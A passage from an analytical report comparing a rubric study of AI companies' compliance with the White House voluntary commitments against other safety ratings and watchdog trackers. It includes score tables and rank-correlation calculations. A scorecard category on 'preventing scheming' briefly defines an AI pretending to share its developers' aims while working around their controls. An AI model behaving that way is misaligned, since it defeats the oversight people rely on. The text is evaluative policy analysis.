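The scorers also treated text models inconsistently. OpenAI's o1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 produce only text, yet the scorers judged these companies on their other products. They considered only the flagship models of IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, and gave those companies points by default. A company with a text-only flagship could therefore have scored 100% even if it also had an image generator that didn't watermark its images.

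### Public reporting

Companies score points on four of the seven reporting indicators by describing what their model can do, where it falls short, and which uses suit it or don't. They earned 55 of the 64 points available for these, or 86%. On the other three, companies score points by reporting what they found out about possible harm, and they earned 17 of 48, or 35%.

Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for safety evaluations. The criteria require evaluations of severe risks, such as child safety or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A CBRN evaluation might test whether a model gives an untrained person real help in making a weapon. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety results for their flagship models, but the scorers gave them zeros because the results did not cover CBRN. Cohere also got a zero because it reported only on toxicity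 and bias.

A company that ran no weapons tests and published all its other results would have kept this promise. The White House asked companies to report "the safety evaluations conducted", which covers only the tests a company ran. It also let them withhold results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. There is still a good case for the stricter standard, because the White House did mention dangerous capabilities, and tests for offensive or biased output reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

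That company might well have broken the first commitment, which does require red-teaming for weapons risks. Nvidia lost a point on that commitment too, partly for saying too little about CBRN, so it seems to have lost points twice for the same gap.

The scorers also applied the requirement unevenly. The criteria give CBRN as an example, but the scorers treated it as a condition for IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. They justified Anthropic's point by citing autonomous replication and cybersecurity, and Google's by citing only "potential misuse", though both companies may also have published CBRN results. Apple reported how its models responded to adversarial prompts and how harmful human raters found the output, but it got a zero with no explanation of what was missing.

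Giving IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia the point would raise the average for public reporting from 64% to 67%. Microsoft would also tie with Google in the overall ranking at 23 points.

Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they tested but not what they found. Google's report on Gemini, for example, covers three types of external testing but gives no results, so readers can't tell from it whether Google found any serious problems before release.

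Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned both this point and the one for safety evaluations. Oddly, IBM got a point for publishing red-teaming results but none of the three points for red-teaming itself.

The scorers' reasons for giving OpenAI a point on societal risks and Meta a zero are hard to reconcile. They credited OpenAI for assessing CBRN risks and the effects of o1 on different occupations. They denied Meta the point because its tests covered cybersecurity, child safety and CBRN but not fairness and bias. OpenAI may also have reported on bias, but the scorers don't mention it in explaining the point.

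OpenAI seems to have faced a stricter standard on limitations than Google or Cohere. It got a zero because its o1 system card covers a number of safety challenges but lacks a "comprehensive description" of the model's limitations, which the criteria don't require. Google passed with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. This makes OpenAI's zero weaker evidence of a broken promise. Its zero for appropriate uses is better justified, because the usage policies the scorers found list only prohibited uses.

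### Research on societal risks

The seventh commitment is the vaguest. In a single sentence, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues point out that protecting children could mean stopping a model from generating sexual abuse material or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. They gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment.

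Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. Meta's platforms also use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Wang and colleagues say this prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but the encryption did not affect Meta's score.

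It isn't obvious that Meta should have lost its point over encrypted messaging. Encryption protects the privacy of everyone who uses it, and companies promised to advance privacy in the same sentence as they promised to protect children. A scorer who took away the point would have to decide how much privacy to give up for how much detection, and the White House offered no guidance on that. Encrypted messaging also has little to do with generative AI. Still, under this way of scoring, the eleven points for child protection show only that each company did something for children. A company could earn one even if its products made children less safe overall.

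Some of the steps were also small. Anthropic earned its point by reporting abuse material to the National Center, which US law already requires of online services that find it.

The scorers were much stricter about trust and safety teams and wanted evidence that these teams had resources or authority. Google passed because its Trust and Safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a product launches. Inflection passed because its safety team could block malicious users and put safeguards in place.

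Most of the other companies had a group similar to a trust and safety team, but it didn't qualify. Microsoft had a responsible AI council, Cohere a Responsibility Council, Apple a Responsible AI team and OpenAI a Safety and Security Committee. The scorers found either no mention of a trust and safety team or no evidence that the company had empowered one. The name seems to have mattered less for Inflection, whose "safety team" qualified.

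Inflection's point may also have been out of date. It was based on a policy from 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, so the team mentioned in the policy may not have existed in the same form at the end of 2024.

For safety research, a company needed to produce research or tools for building safeguards and running safety evaluations. Adobe's research on fairness did not count, but Apple's work on reducing toxic output did. For privacy, the work had to concern either what language models generate from prompts or how the company stores users' data. Google was the only company to earn all four points.

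### Information sharing

Every signatory got a point for belonging to NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which satisfies the promise to join a forum. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members share sensitive information through the consortium, so they did not count membership towards the other three points.

Only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, got the point for sharing information with government. The information had to be non-public, and the company had to share it through a lasting arrangement whose main purpose was safety. The scorers therefore rejected Palantir's government contracts, Nvidia's work with the defence research agency DARPA and an annual forum that Adobe holds with officials. Salesforce had published more than twenty articles that might be useful to government, but these did not count because they were public.

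Anthropic and OpenAI qualified because each had signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. The memoranda gave the institute access to the companies' new models before and after release.

The standard for sharing with other companies was lower in practice. Nine companies got that point, six of them for membership of the Frontier Model Forum. IBM and Salesforce got it for belonging to the AI Alliance, an association of developers and researchers that promotes open and responsible AI. The criteria require companies to exchange non-public information about risks, but the scorers cite no evidence that Alliance members do this. They rejected Inflection's membership of the Partnership on AI and Adobe's role in C2PA as grounds for the point because such evidence was missing.

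Scale AI is the ninth, and its point is doubtful. The paper's overall chart of scores includes the point, but the table for Scale AI does not, because the company's partnerships were commercial. This is why the chart totals 256 points and the company tables total 255.

Stability AI earned the point for a forum that shares information on risks because it had committed to sharing information about child sexual abuse material. The scorers therefore accepted one promise as evidence that the company had kept another, although elsewhere they gave no credit for plans.

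### Government testing agreements since 2024

A testing agreement is better evidence than most of what the scorers had, because the other party is a government body that can confirm the agreement exists. Private sharing is hard to prove publicly, but an agreement lets outsiders learn that a company hands over its models without seeing what the testers found. In late 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which is evidence that both companies used their agreements.

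The Trump administration has since turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI never signed the White House commitments. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

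The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

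Google and Microsoft would now very probably earn the point they missed. That would raise the number of companies with the point from two to four, and the average score for information sharing from 53% to 56%. Both companies would then have full marks for this commitment, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do.

Meta had no such agreement in June 2026. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, described Meta as the only major US developer that had yet to sign one. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) also reported that the White House was urging Meta to join the voluntary programme, and its title suggests that talks were fairly advanced.

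In August the White House invited Meta, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and, by one report, Google, to discuss a set of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. An invitation to a meeting would not earn the point. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) adds that the White House did not explain how it would report the results or whether it would publish any.

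These agreements cover only part of what companies promised to share. CAISI concentrates on national security, while the White House commitment also covers trust and safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards. A company can also let the government test a model without sharing what it already knows about that model. NIST did not break down its 40 evaluations by company, so outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that submits every major model from one that has submitted a single model.

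The government's side has also changed. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This wouldn't affect any company's score, because the criteria don't cover what the government does with the information. It could affect how much a company is willing to share, particularly one in dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was earlier in the year. Khaleej Times reported that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after it refused some military uses of its models.

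### Society's greatest challenges

Helping citizens understand AI, part of the eighth commitment, is the only indicator that no company met. To pass, a company had to run or support a lasting educational initiative for the public that covered all four subjects the White House named: the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of the technology.

OpenAI came closest with the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which it launched with Microsoft to promote AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. The scorers rejected the fund because its description mentioned understanding AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. This is a very literal reading, since a course that teaches voters what AI can do would presumably teach them something about deepfakes, which are an impact, and about chatbots' mistakes, which are a limitation.

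The scorers gave Microsoft a zero after considering a series in which the comedian Trevor Noah discussed how AI might help with global problems, which they dismissed as a one-off. They don't mention the fund in their explanation for Microsoft, even though the company was a partner in it. They would presumably have rejected it for the same reason they gave for OpenAI.

Anthropic helped run an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to a set of principles for an AI system, and Meta held a forum to ask members of the public how chatbots should behave. The scorers counted neither because the exercises consulted people rather than taught them. That seems fair, although participants probably learn something.

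All sixteen companies failed this indicator, probably because of both the companies and the criteria. The scorers found no programme aimed at ordinary citizens for several of the companies, including Google, Cohere and IBM. But a programme that covered three of the four subjects well would also have scored zero. The indicator doesn't affect the ranking, since every company loses the same point. Without it, the average score across the whole study would be 55% instead of 53%.

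The other two indicators give OpenAI its one-point lead over Anthropic, and both of OpenAI's points on them are open to question.

OpenAI earned the point for research and development by working with Color Health, a healthcare company, to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. The criteria require the work to be motivated by public benefit, not commercial gain. Amazon didn't get the point because its services for drug development and energy saving were commercial. Palantir passed with a partnership to supply its software to an energy company. That looks at least as commercial as Amazon's work, and the scorers' reasons don't explain the difference.

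They also had to decide which problems were serious enough to count. They called Cohere's Aya project, which builds AI for many languages, "highly commendable" but not comparable to treating cancer. Scale AI passed with a partnership on international security. IBM passed with $30 million in technology and services for water management, which is much closer to the White House's own examples.

OpenAI earned its training point for a free course, made with the non-profit Common Sense Media, that teaches schoolteachers the basics of AI. Nvidia had a certification for educators, but the scorers rejected it because it did not target workers or the broader public. Teachers are workers, so OpenAI's point is defensible, but that makes Nvidia's zero harder to justify. Anthropic's courses did not count because they taught people to use Claude and were not aimed specifically at students or workers.

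If OpenAI lost either point, it would tie with Anthropic for first place, so its lead depends partly on whether a course for teachers counts as training for workers. More precise wording from the White House would have settled some of these cases.

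## Watchdog trackers and ratings of company claims

Few people besides Wang and colleagues have scored the signatories one commitment at a time. Adam Jones scored them on a single commitment by testing how they handled reports of flaws. Other watchdogs and journalists have mostly asked related questions, such as how ready companies are for extreme risks or what companies say about their own progress. Their verdicts often differ widely from the rubric study's, partly because they asked different questions and partly because they had different rules about evidence.

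### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 to track what AI companies were doing about safety. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". When AI Lab Watch added a page listing the companies' commitments that May, he said it was "not connected to the scorecard", which grades companies on what he thinks they should do, whether or not they have promised to.

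Stein-Perlman replaced the original scorecard with a new one in May 2025. The latest known edition (AI Lab Watch, 2025) covers seven companies and was current to 13 July 2025. The table shows the five that signed the White House commitments, with their scores from the rubric study in the last row. In the second category, "scheming" means an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while working to get round their controls.

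| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 15% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
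| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| **Weighted total** | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| **Rubric study** | | 80% | 77% | 83% | 67% | 73% |

These five companies average about 15% on the scorecard and 76% in the rubric study. Microsoft has the widest gap, with 3% and 73%. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft many of its points for steps that have no obvious place in Stein-Perlman's categories, such as marking AI-generated images, joining the NIST consortium and listing prohibited uses.

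Even where the subjects overlap, he asks for much more than the rubric study does. On security, he wants companies to prepare to protect their weights and code from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points for weight security in the rubric study, but he gave them 3%, 0% and 0%. These scores are consistent because the rubric study's indicators require so little.

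The results on information sharing are harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues gave Meta three of four points, all for membership of industry and government groups. Stein-Perlman looked for information about incidents, risks and capabilities, and gave Meta 0%. He gave 28% to xAI, which never signed the commitments. Membership of such groups may be a poor guide to how much information a company shares.

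The totals are low because his criteria are hard to meet. The weights he chose have little effect, since no company's total would change by more than two percentage points if all seven categories counted equally. He describes the scores on particular criteria as largely judgment calls.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great" about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. In the rubric study, 50% means that a company earned fifteen of thirty points, each for a named duty. On AI Lab Watch, it means that a company has done half of what one well-informed person thinks it should, with each item weighted by importance. Stein-Perlman kept the numbers because he thought they were much better than nothing and knew of no better substitute.

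Stein-Perlman, like Wang and colleagues, had trouble scoring security. After the 2024 launch, a reader objected that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman replied that he had the same impression but couldn't capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria and public information, and he asked for suggestions. The rubric study later gave Google one point for weight security and Anthropic two, which may well be the wrong order.

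AI Lab Watch also has a page of "integrity incidents", cases in which a company seems to have misled people or broken its word. According to AI Lab Watch's *New page integrity*, Stein-Perlman originally wanted to compare the companies but gave up because he had little confidence in any overall judgment he could justify to others. He knew of no incidents at xAI, leaving aside Elon Musk's personal affairs, because the company never talked about safety, and he warned readers not to conclude that it was trustworthy. Companies that make fewer promises have fewer to break, so a company that says nothing does better on this page, though it loses points in the rubric study.

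### Most commitments "technically" met

In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed the White House commitments, Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of them but that the implementation was often weak, according to Transformer. In the same article, he said that companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments.

"Most companies, most commitments" is a more favorable assessment than the rubric study's average of 53%. Part of the difference is probably due to which companies he had in mind. The article was about the leading developers that signed in July 2023, and those seven average 69% in that study.

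The rest comes mainly from how Stein-Perlman read the text. He asked whether a company had done enough to satisfy a commitment's wording, which is easy when the wording is vague. Wang and colleagues wanted published proof of each separate duty. For bug bounties, for example, the White House offered two routes. All seven of the first signatories earned a point for at least one route, so on a lenient reading all seven kept the promise. The rubric study scored both routes, and the seven companies earned 10 of 14 points, or 71%.

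The lenient reader wasn't always the kinder one, since Stein-Perlman was harder on OpenAI's bounty than the scorers were.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reached a much harsher verdict on the same commitment at about the same time. Almost a year after the first companies signed, it judged that few signatories had kept their promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws, although some did pay researchers. It wanted Congress to set up bounties for AI safety and protect independent researchers from legal action.

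The Federation and Stein-Perlman seem to have mostly agreed on the facts, and both knew that companies were paying for reports of some kinds of flaw. They disagreed about whether a programme that leaves out many flaws specific to AI kept the companies' promise, and the White House text doesn't settle that.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible AI without much follow-through. He pointed out that even when a company claimed to have red-teamed its models thoroughly, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what it had tested for. The rubric study later found that only five of the sixteen companies had published results from adversarial testing, which supports his point.

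EPIC also filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of the data used to train its newer models. That may be a good objection, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke a White House commitment, because training data isn't among the things the companies agreed to report.

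The Biden administration was easier to satisfy than Wang and colleagues. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, quotes Ben Buchanan, the administration's special adviser on AI, saying that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Buchanan seems to have been satisfied that the reports existed and described some testing. Wang and colleagues asked seven questions about the reports' contents, and the signatories averaged 64%.

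### The Brennan Center's ratings

The Brennan Center's December 2024 request to Amazon covered both the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The center gave Amazon until mid-January to reply. Twenty-seven AI companies and social media platforms signed the accord at a security conference in Munich in February 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

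The ratings in the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) cover only the accord, so they don't show whether companies kept their White House commitments. They are still a useful comparison because the accord also has eight commitments, some on the same subjects, such as marking AI-generated content and educating the public, and because the Brennan Center used a very different rule about evidence.

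It collected what the companies had written on three occasions:

- replies to a letter that Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024;
- progress updates for the accord's own website in September 2024;
- replies to the Brennan Center's request in December 2024.

The Brennan Center used each company's own account to rate each commitment as met, partly met, or having no reported progress. The appendix, its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the researchers assumed good faith and accepted written claims as true. They looked only at the companies' replies and any web pages linked in them. The top rating is therefore "commitment met per self-report".

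A claim still had to be specific to get the top rating. Google wrote in its update for the accord's website that it supported media literacy efforts. The Brennan Center rated this as partly meeting the commitment on public education. In its reply to Warner, Google described information panels about elections, €25 million for media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund, and the Brennan Center rated that reply as meeting the same commitment.

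Each company's overall rating for a commitment is the best of its three ratings. Google is therefore rated as having met the commitment on public education. If it had ignored the senator's letter, it would have been rated as having only partly met the commitment, despite spending the same money on the same programmes. This method favours companies that answer every request.

Google scored zero on the closest equivalent in the rubric study, the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The two promises differ slightly, since a course on spotting false news needn't explain how AI works. The scoring standards also differ. The Brennan Center gave its top rating to companies that reported doing most of the accord's example actions, while Wang and colleagues required a programme to cover all four subjects the White House named.

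The Brennan Center and Wang and colleagues both failed Anthropic on public education, for different reasons. Anthropic's reply to Warner addressed the accord's seven other commitments but not this one, so the Brennan Center rated the reply as not meeting it. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence themselves and found nothing they counted as education.

Accepting a company's word doesn't always produce a more generous rating than asking for proof. Stability AI told the Brennan Center that it belonged to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, as evidence of its work with other companies. The Brennan Center complained that the company had described no concrete contribution. The rubric study gave Stability AI the full point for working on common standards for content provenance. Its scorers could only choose yes or no, so they had no way to record that a case was weak.

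### Silence after a direct question

The Brennan Center also counted silence against companies, but it had asked them first. In about two-thirds of the cases where it rated a commitment as not met, the company had submitted no report. In the rest, the company's report didn't mention the commitment.

A company's failure to answer a direct question should be stronger evidence than missing information on its website, because the company knows that someone wants the information. How much stronger depends on who is asking. About 85% of the companies gave the senator at least some information, but only twelve of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Several companies clearly had something to report but didn't share it with the think tank. A missing reply to the senator, who chaired the intelligence committee, is therefore better evidence about a company's conduct than a missing reply to the Brennan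 Center, which doesn't show much.

The Brennan Center rated Zefr "not applicable" for Senator Warner's letter because his office had never contacted the company.

The Brennan Center used the same rating for commitments that didn't fit a company's business. For example, Arm, which designs computer processors, did not have to show that it had a policy on deceptive election content. This avoids the problem with the rubric study's default points, but its weakness is that the Brennan Center also accepted a company's own statement that a commitment didn't apply to it.

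The researchers also judged companies more strictly where the accord bound them to do something than where it only suggested what they might do. The rubric study gave every indicator the same weight, regardless of how firmly the promise was worded.

### What companies say about themselves

Companies also report on their own progress when journalists ask. For her November 2024 article, Miller got detailed updates from six of the first seven signatories, while Inflection sent a general statement from its chief executive. Earlier in 2024, MIT Technology Review had sent companies a questionnaire about the commitments.

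All seven companies told Miller that they red-teamed their models internally and externally or were working on it. Wang and colleagues gave them 10 of the 14 possible points on the first two red-teaming indicators, while taking the companies at their word would have given them all 14. Amazon and Microsoft got no point for external testing, and Inflection got no points for internal or external testing.

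The gap is wider for insider threats. Miller reports that the companies said they were taking extra measures against them, but only Anthropic scored a point for an insider threat programme. A statement to a journalist couldn't earn the point, because the scorers excluded press reports. The companies' claim is also rather general. Miller's example is Google's Secure AI Framework, which Google described as having the support of central security teams, and that description doesn't concern insiders. The Brennan Center would presumably have rated the claim as partly meeting the commitment.

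Companies' self-reports match their scores most closely on content provenance, where outsiders can check the product. Microsoft told Miller it had been attaching provenance data to images made with DALL-E 3 since late 2023, and Amazon said it watermarked every image from its Titan generator by default. Anyone who downloads one of Microsoft's images can look for the data, whereas the public cannot check who has access to Amazon's model weights.

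For the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, Anthropic said that Pfizer and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute were using Claude to fight cancer. If the scorers had accepted this claim, Anthropic would have gained a point for research and development and tied with OpenAI for first place. But they might have rejected it as commercial, as they did Amazon's work on drug development, because a drug company that pays to use Claude is a customer.

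Miller noticed that none of the companies used the word "audit" in their updates. The companies described tests by their own staff, by experts they had chosen and by government institutes. Nobody in a position to check had gone through the eight commitments and confirmed that any company was keeping them.

Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments is a more lasting kind of self-report. Miller described it in 2024 as an effort to encourage discussion of standards among AI developers. Outsiders can use such a page to see what a company believes it has promised and to notice when the wording changes. But the company decides which practices to list and has little reason to list the promises it hasn't kept.

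Wang and colleagues did not always accept what a company published about itself. For example, they gave Salesforce a zero for its bug bounty and Meta a zero for insider threats.

A middle rating like the Brennan Center's would have separated these cases from companies that had published nothing. On weight security alone, giving half a point to each of the about 14 near misses would raise the average from 23% to about 38%, with no change in what any company had done or published.

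## How the scores compare with other safety ratings

Some ratings cover the same companies but are not based on the White House commitments. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades companies' overall safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the French non-profit SaferAI, scores companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their models. All three ratings put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and the Transparency Index puts IBM, which ranked seventh in the rubric study, far ahead of both. Most of the differences between the ratings come from what the raters chose to measure.

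### Who scores what

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its latest Safety Index in July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June. The index covers nine companies, only four of which signed the White House commitments: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment;
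- current harms;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

Wang and colleagues relied almost entirely on companies' own documents. The institute also uses press reports, outside benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which all four signatories answered.

Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company on the domains they know best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades. It seems to round down to the final letter grade, since Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66 points, just short of the 2.7 that normally earns a B-.

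SaferAI's evidence is much narrower. Stelling and colleagues read only companies' frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company will identify and handle catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Test results in a model card don't count towards a company's score. They assessed twelve companies, eight of them signatories, on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework never mentions the practice, to 100%, if it describes the practice to the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

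Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) reported an earlier round of SaferAI's scores. The scores from Stelling and colleagues date from later in 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its current figures may differ.

The Transparency Index has 100 indicators, covering the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies, six of which signed the commitments. They asked the companies to write reports on their own practices and discussed the results with them. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, a page from the research centre behind the index (Stanford CRFM, 2025), shows that Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI submitted their own reports and that the index team compiled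 Anthropic's.

### The nine signatories with other ratings

The table gives each company's rank among the signatories in each rating, followed by its score. Wan and colleagues put five of the six signatories they rated in a middle group that averaged 36 out of 100. The ranks within that group follow the order in which Wan and colleagues list the companies, which appears to be by score.

| Company | Rubric study (evidence to 31 December 2024) | SaferAI (2025) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | Safety Index (evidence to 3 June 2026) |
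|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st, 83% | 2nd, 33% | 5th, middle group | 2nd, C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 2nd, 80% | 1st, 34% | 2nd, middle group | 1st, C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 3rd, 77% | 4th, 20% | 3rd, middle group | 3rd, C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 4th, 73% | Joint 5th, 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | Joint 5th, 67% | Joint 5th, 18% | 4th, middle group | Not rated |
| Meta | Joint 5th, 67% | 3rd, 21% | 6th, middle group | 4th, D+ (1.32) |
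| IBM | 7th, 53% | Not rated | 1st, 95 | Not rated |
| Nvidia | Joint 8th, 50% | 7th, 16% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Cohere | 11th, 43% | 8th, 8% | Not rated | Not rated |

The other seven signatories appear in none of the three ratings. They average 37% in the rubric study, while the nine in the table average 66%, so any comparison with the three ratings leaves out most of the low-scoring companies.

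The ratings also cover different periods. SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025, and the Safety Index extends seventeen months past the rubric study's cut-off. A company could therefore score higher or lower in these ratings than in the rubric study because the company itself changed.

### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated rankings should come out somewhere near 0. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. Companies with equal scores share the average of the places they occupy. With n companies, the formula is:

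correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1))

Eight companies appear in both the rubric study and SaferAI's ratings. If you rank only those eight, Meta's places differ by 2.5, Microsoft's by 1.5, and those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by 1 each. Amazon, Cohere and Nvidia have the same place in both. The squares add up to 11.5:

1 − 6 × 11.5 / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.86

If the two rankings of eight companies were unrelated, a correlation this strong, positive or negative, would occur only about once in a hundred times. But Nvidia and Cohere, which are at the bottom of both rankings, account for much of the correlation. Without them it falls to 0.67, and unrelated rankings of six companies would produce a correlation that strong about one time in six. Those six companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Both rankings therefore place Forum members above Nvidia and Cohere, but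 there is only weak evidence that they order the members similarly.

For the six companies in the Transparency Index, the squares add up to 43.5, and 25 of that comes from IBM, which is last of the six in the rubric study and first in the index:

1 − 6 × 43.5 / (6 × 35) ≈ −0.24

Without IBM, the result is 0.33. You can't conclude much from a correlation that changes sign when one company leaves. (Correcting the formula for tied companies changes these figures by no more than 0.02.)

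Only four companies appear in both the rubric study and the Safety Index, too few for a meaningful correlation. The two rankings of these companies are the same except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. A random ordering of the four would be at least that close one time in six.

### IBM's 95 points

IBM's 95 is the highest score ever on the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues report that on six indicators, IBM was the only company to disclose information. In the rubric study, however, IBM scored zero on red-teaming, model weight security and bug bounties.

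On public reporting, though, IBM did well in both ratings. Wang and colleagues gave it six of the seven points for that commitment, the same as Amazon and Google and one more than Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic earned all seven. The correlation with the Transparency Index across the six companies rises from −0.24 to 0.81 when you count only the seven public reporting indicators. One of the eight commitments might match this well by chance, but public reporting is the one you would have expected in advance to match, because it covers what companies publish about their models.

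Much of the rest of the Transparency Index has no counterpart in the White House text. Companies earn points for disclosing where their training data came from, how they paid the people who produced it, and how much energy and water they used in training. Because the index measures openness, a company that reports using a lot of water earns the same point as one that reports using little, and a company can score high despite poor conduct if it discloses that conduct.

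For the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM could also write its own report and talk to the scorers, whereas in the rubric study Wang and colleagues worked from what their search found. The index includes indicators on model theft, AI bug bounties and outside evaluation of risks. IBM missed only five points in total, so it probably earned points on some of these, and some of its zeros from 2024 might change if someone scored it again.

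None of this helps much with judging IBM on severe risks, since neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute rated it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI leads Anthropic only in the rubric study, by one point. It scored one point higher than Anthropic for privacy and two points lower for public reporting, so its lead depends on two points for work on society's greatest challenges that OpenAI earned and Anthropic didn't. The other ratings have no close equivalent of that commitment.

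Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is just as small in SaferAI's ratings, 34% to 33%. OpenAI did better on identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analysing them (28% to 21%). Anthropic did slightly better on treating risks (41% to 38%) and much better on governance (49% to 35%). Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible only for risk. Governance counts for 25% of the total. If it counted for less than about 19% and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead.

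The gap in the Transparency Index is harder to explain away. OpenAI outscored Anthropic on only two of the 100 indicators, one on AI bug bounties and the other on how long the company keeps users' data, while Anthropic earned other points that OpenAI missed. Anthropic may have missed the bounty point because the indicator requires a public programme and its bounty had been by invitation only.

In the Safety Index, Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where the panel credited it with a broader set of tests and more varied work with outside testers. Anthropic would stay ahead overall under almost any weighting of the domains, so its lead in the index is more robust than either company's one-point lead elsewhere, although it depends on the judgment of seven people.

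AI Lab Watch also put Anthropic first, so OpenAI trails Anthropic in four ratings and leads it in one. The ratings are not entirely independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research. The rubric study and the Transparency Index share two authors, Klyman and Bommasani.

### Meta's changing place

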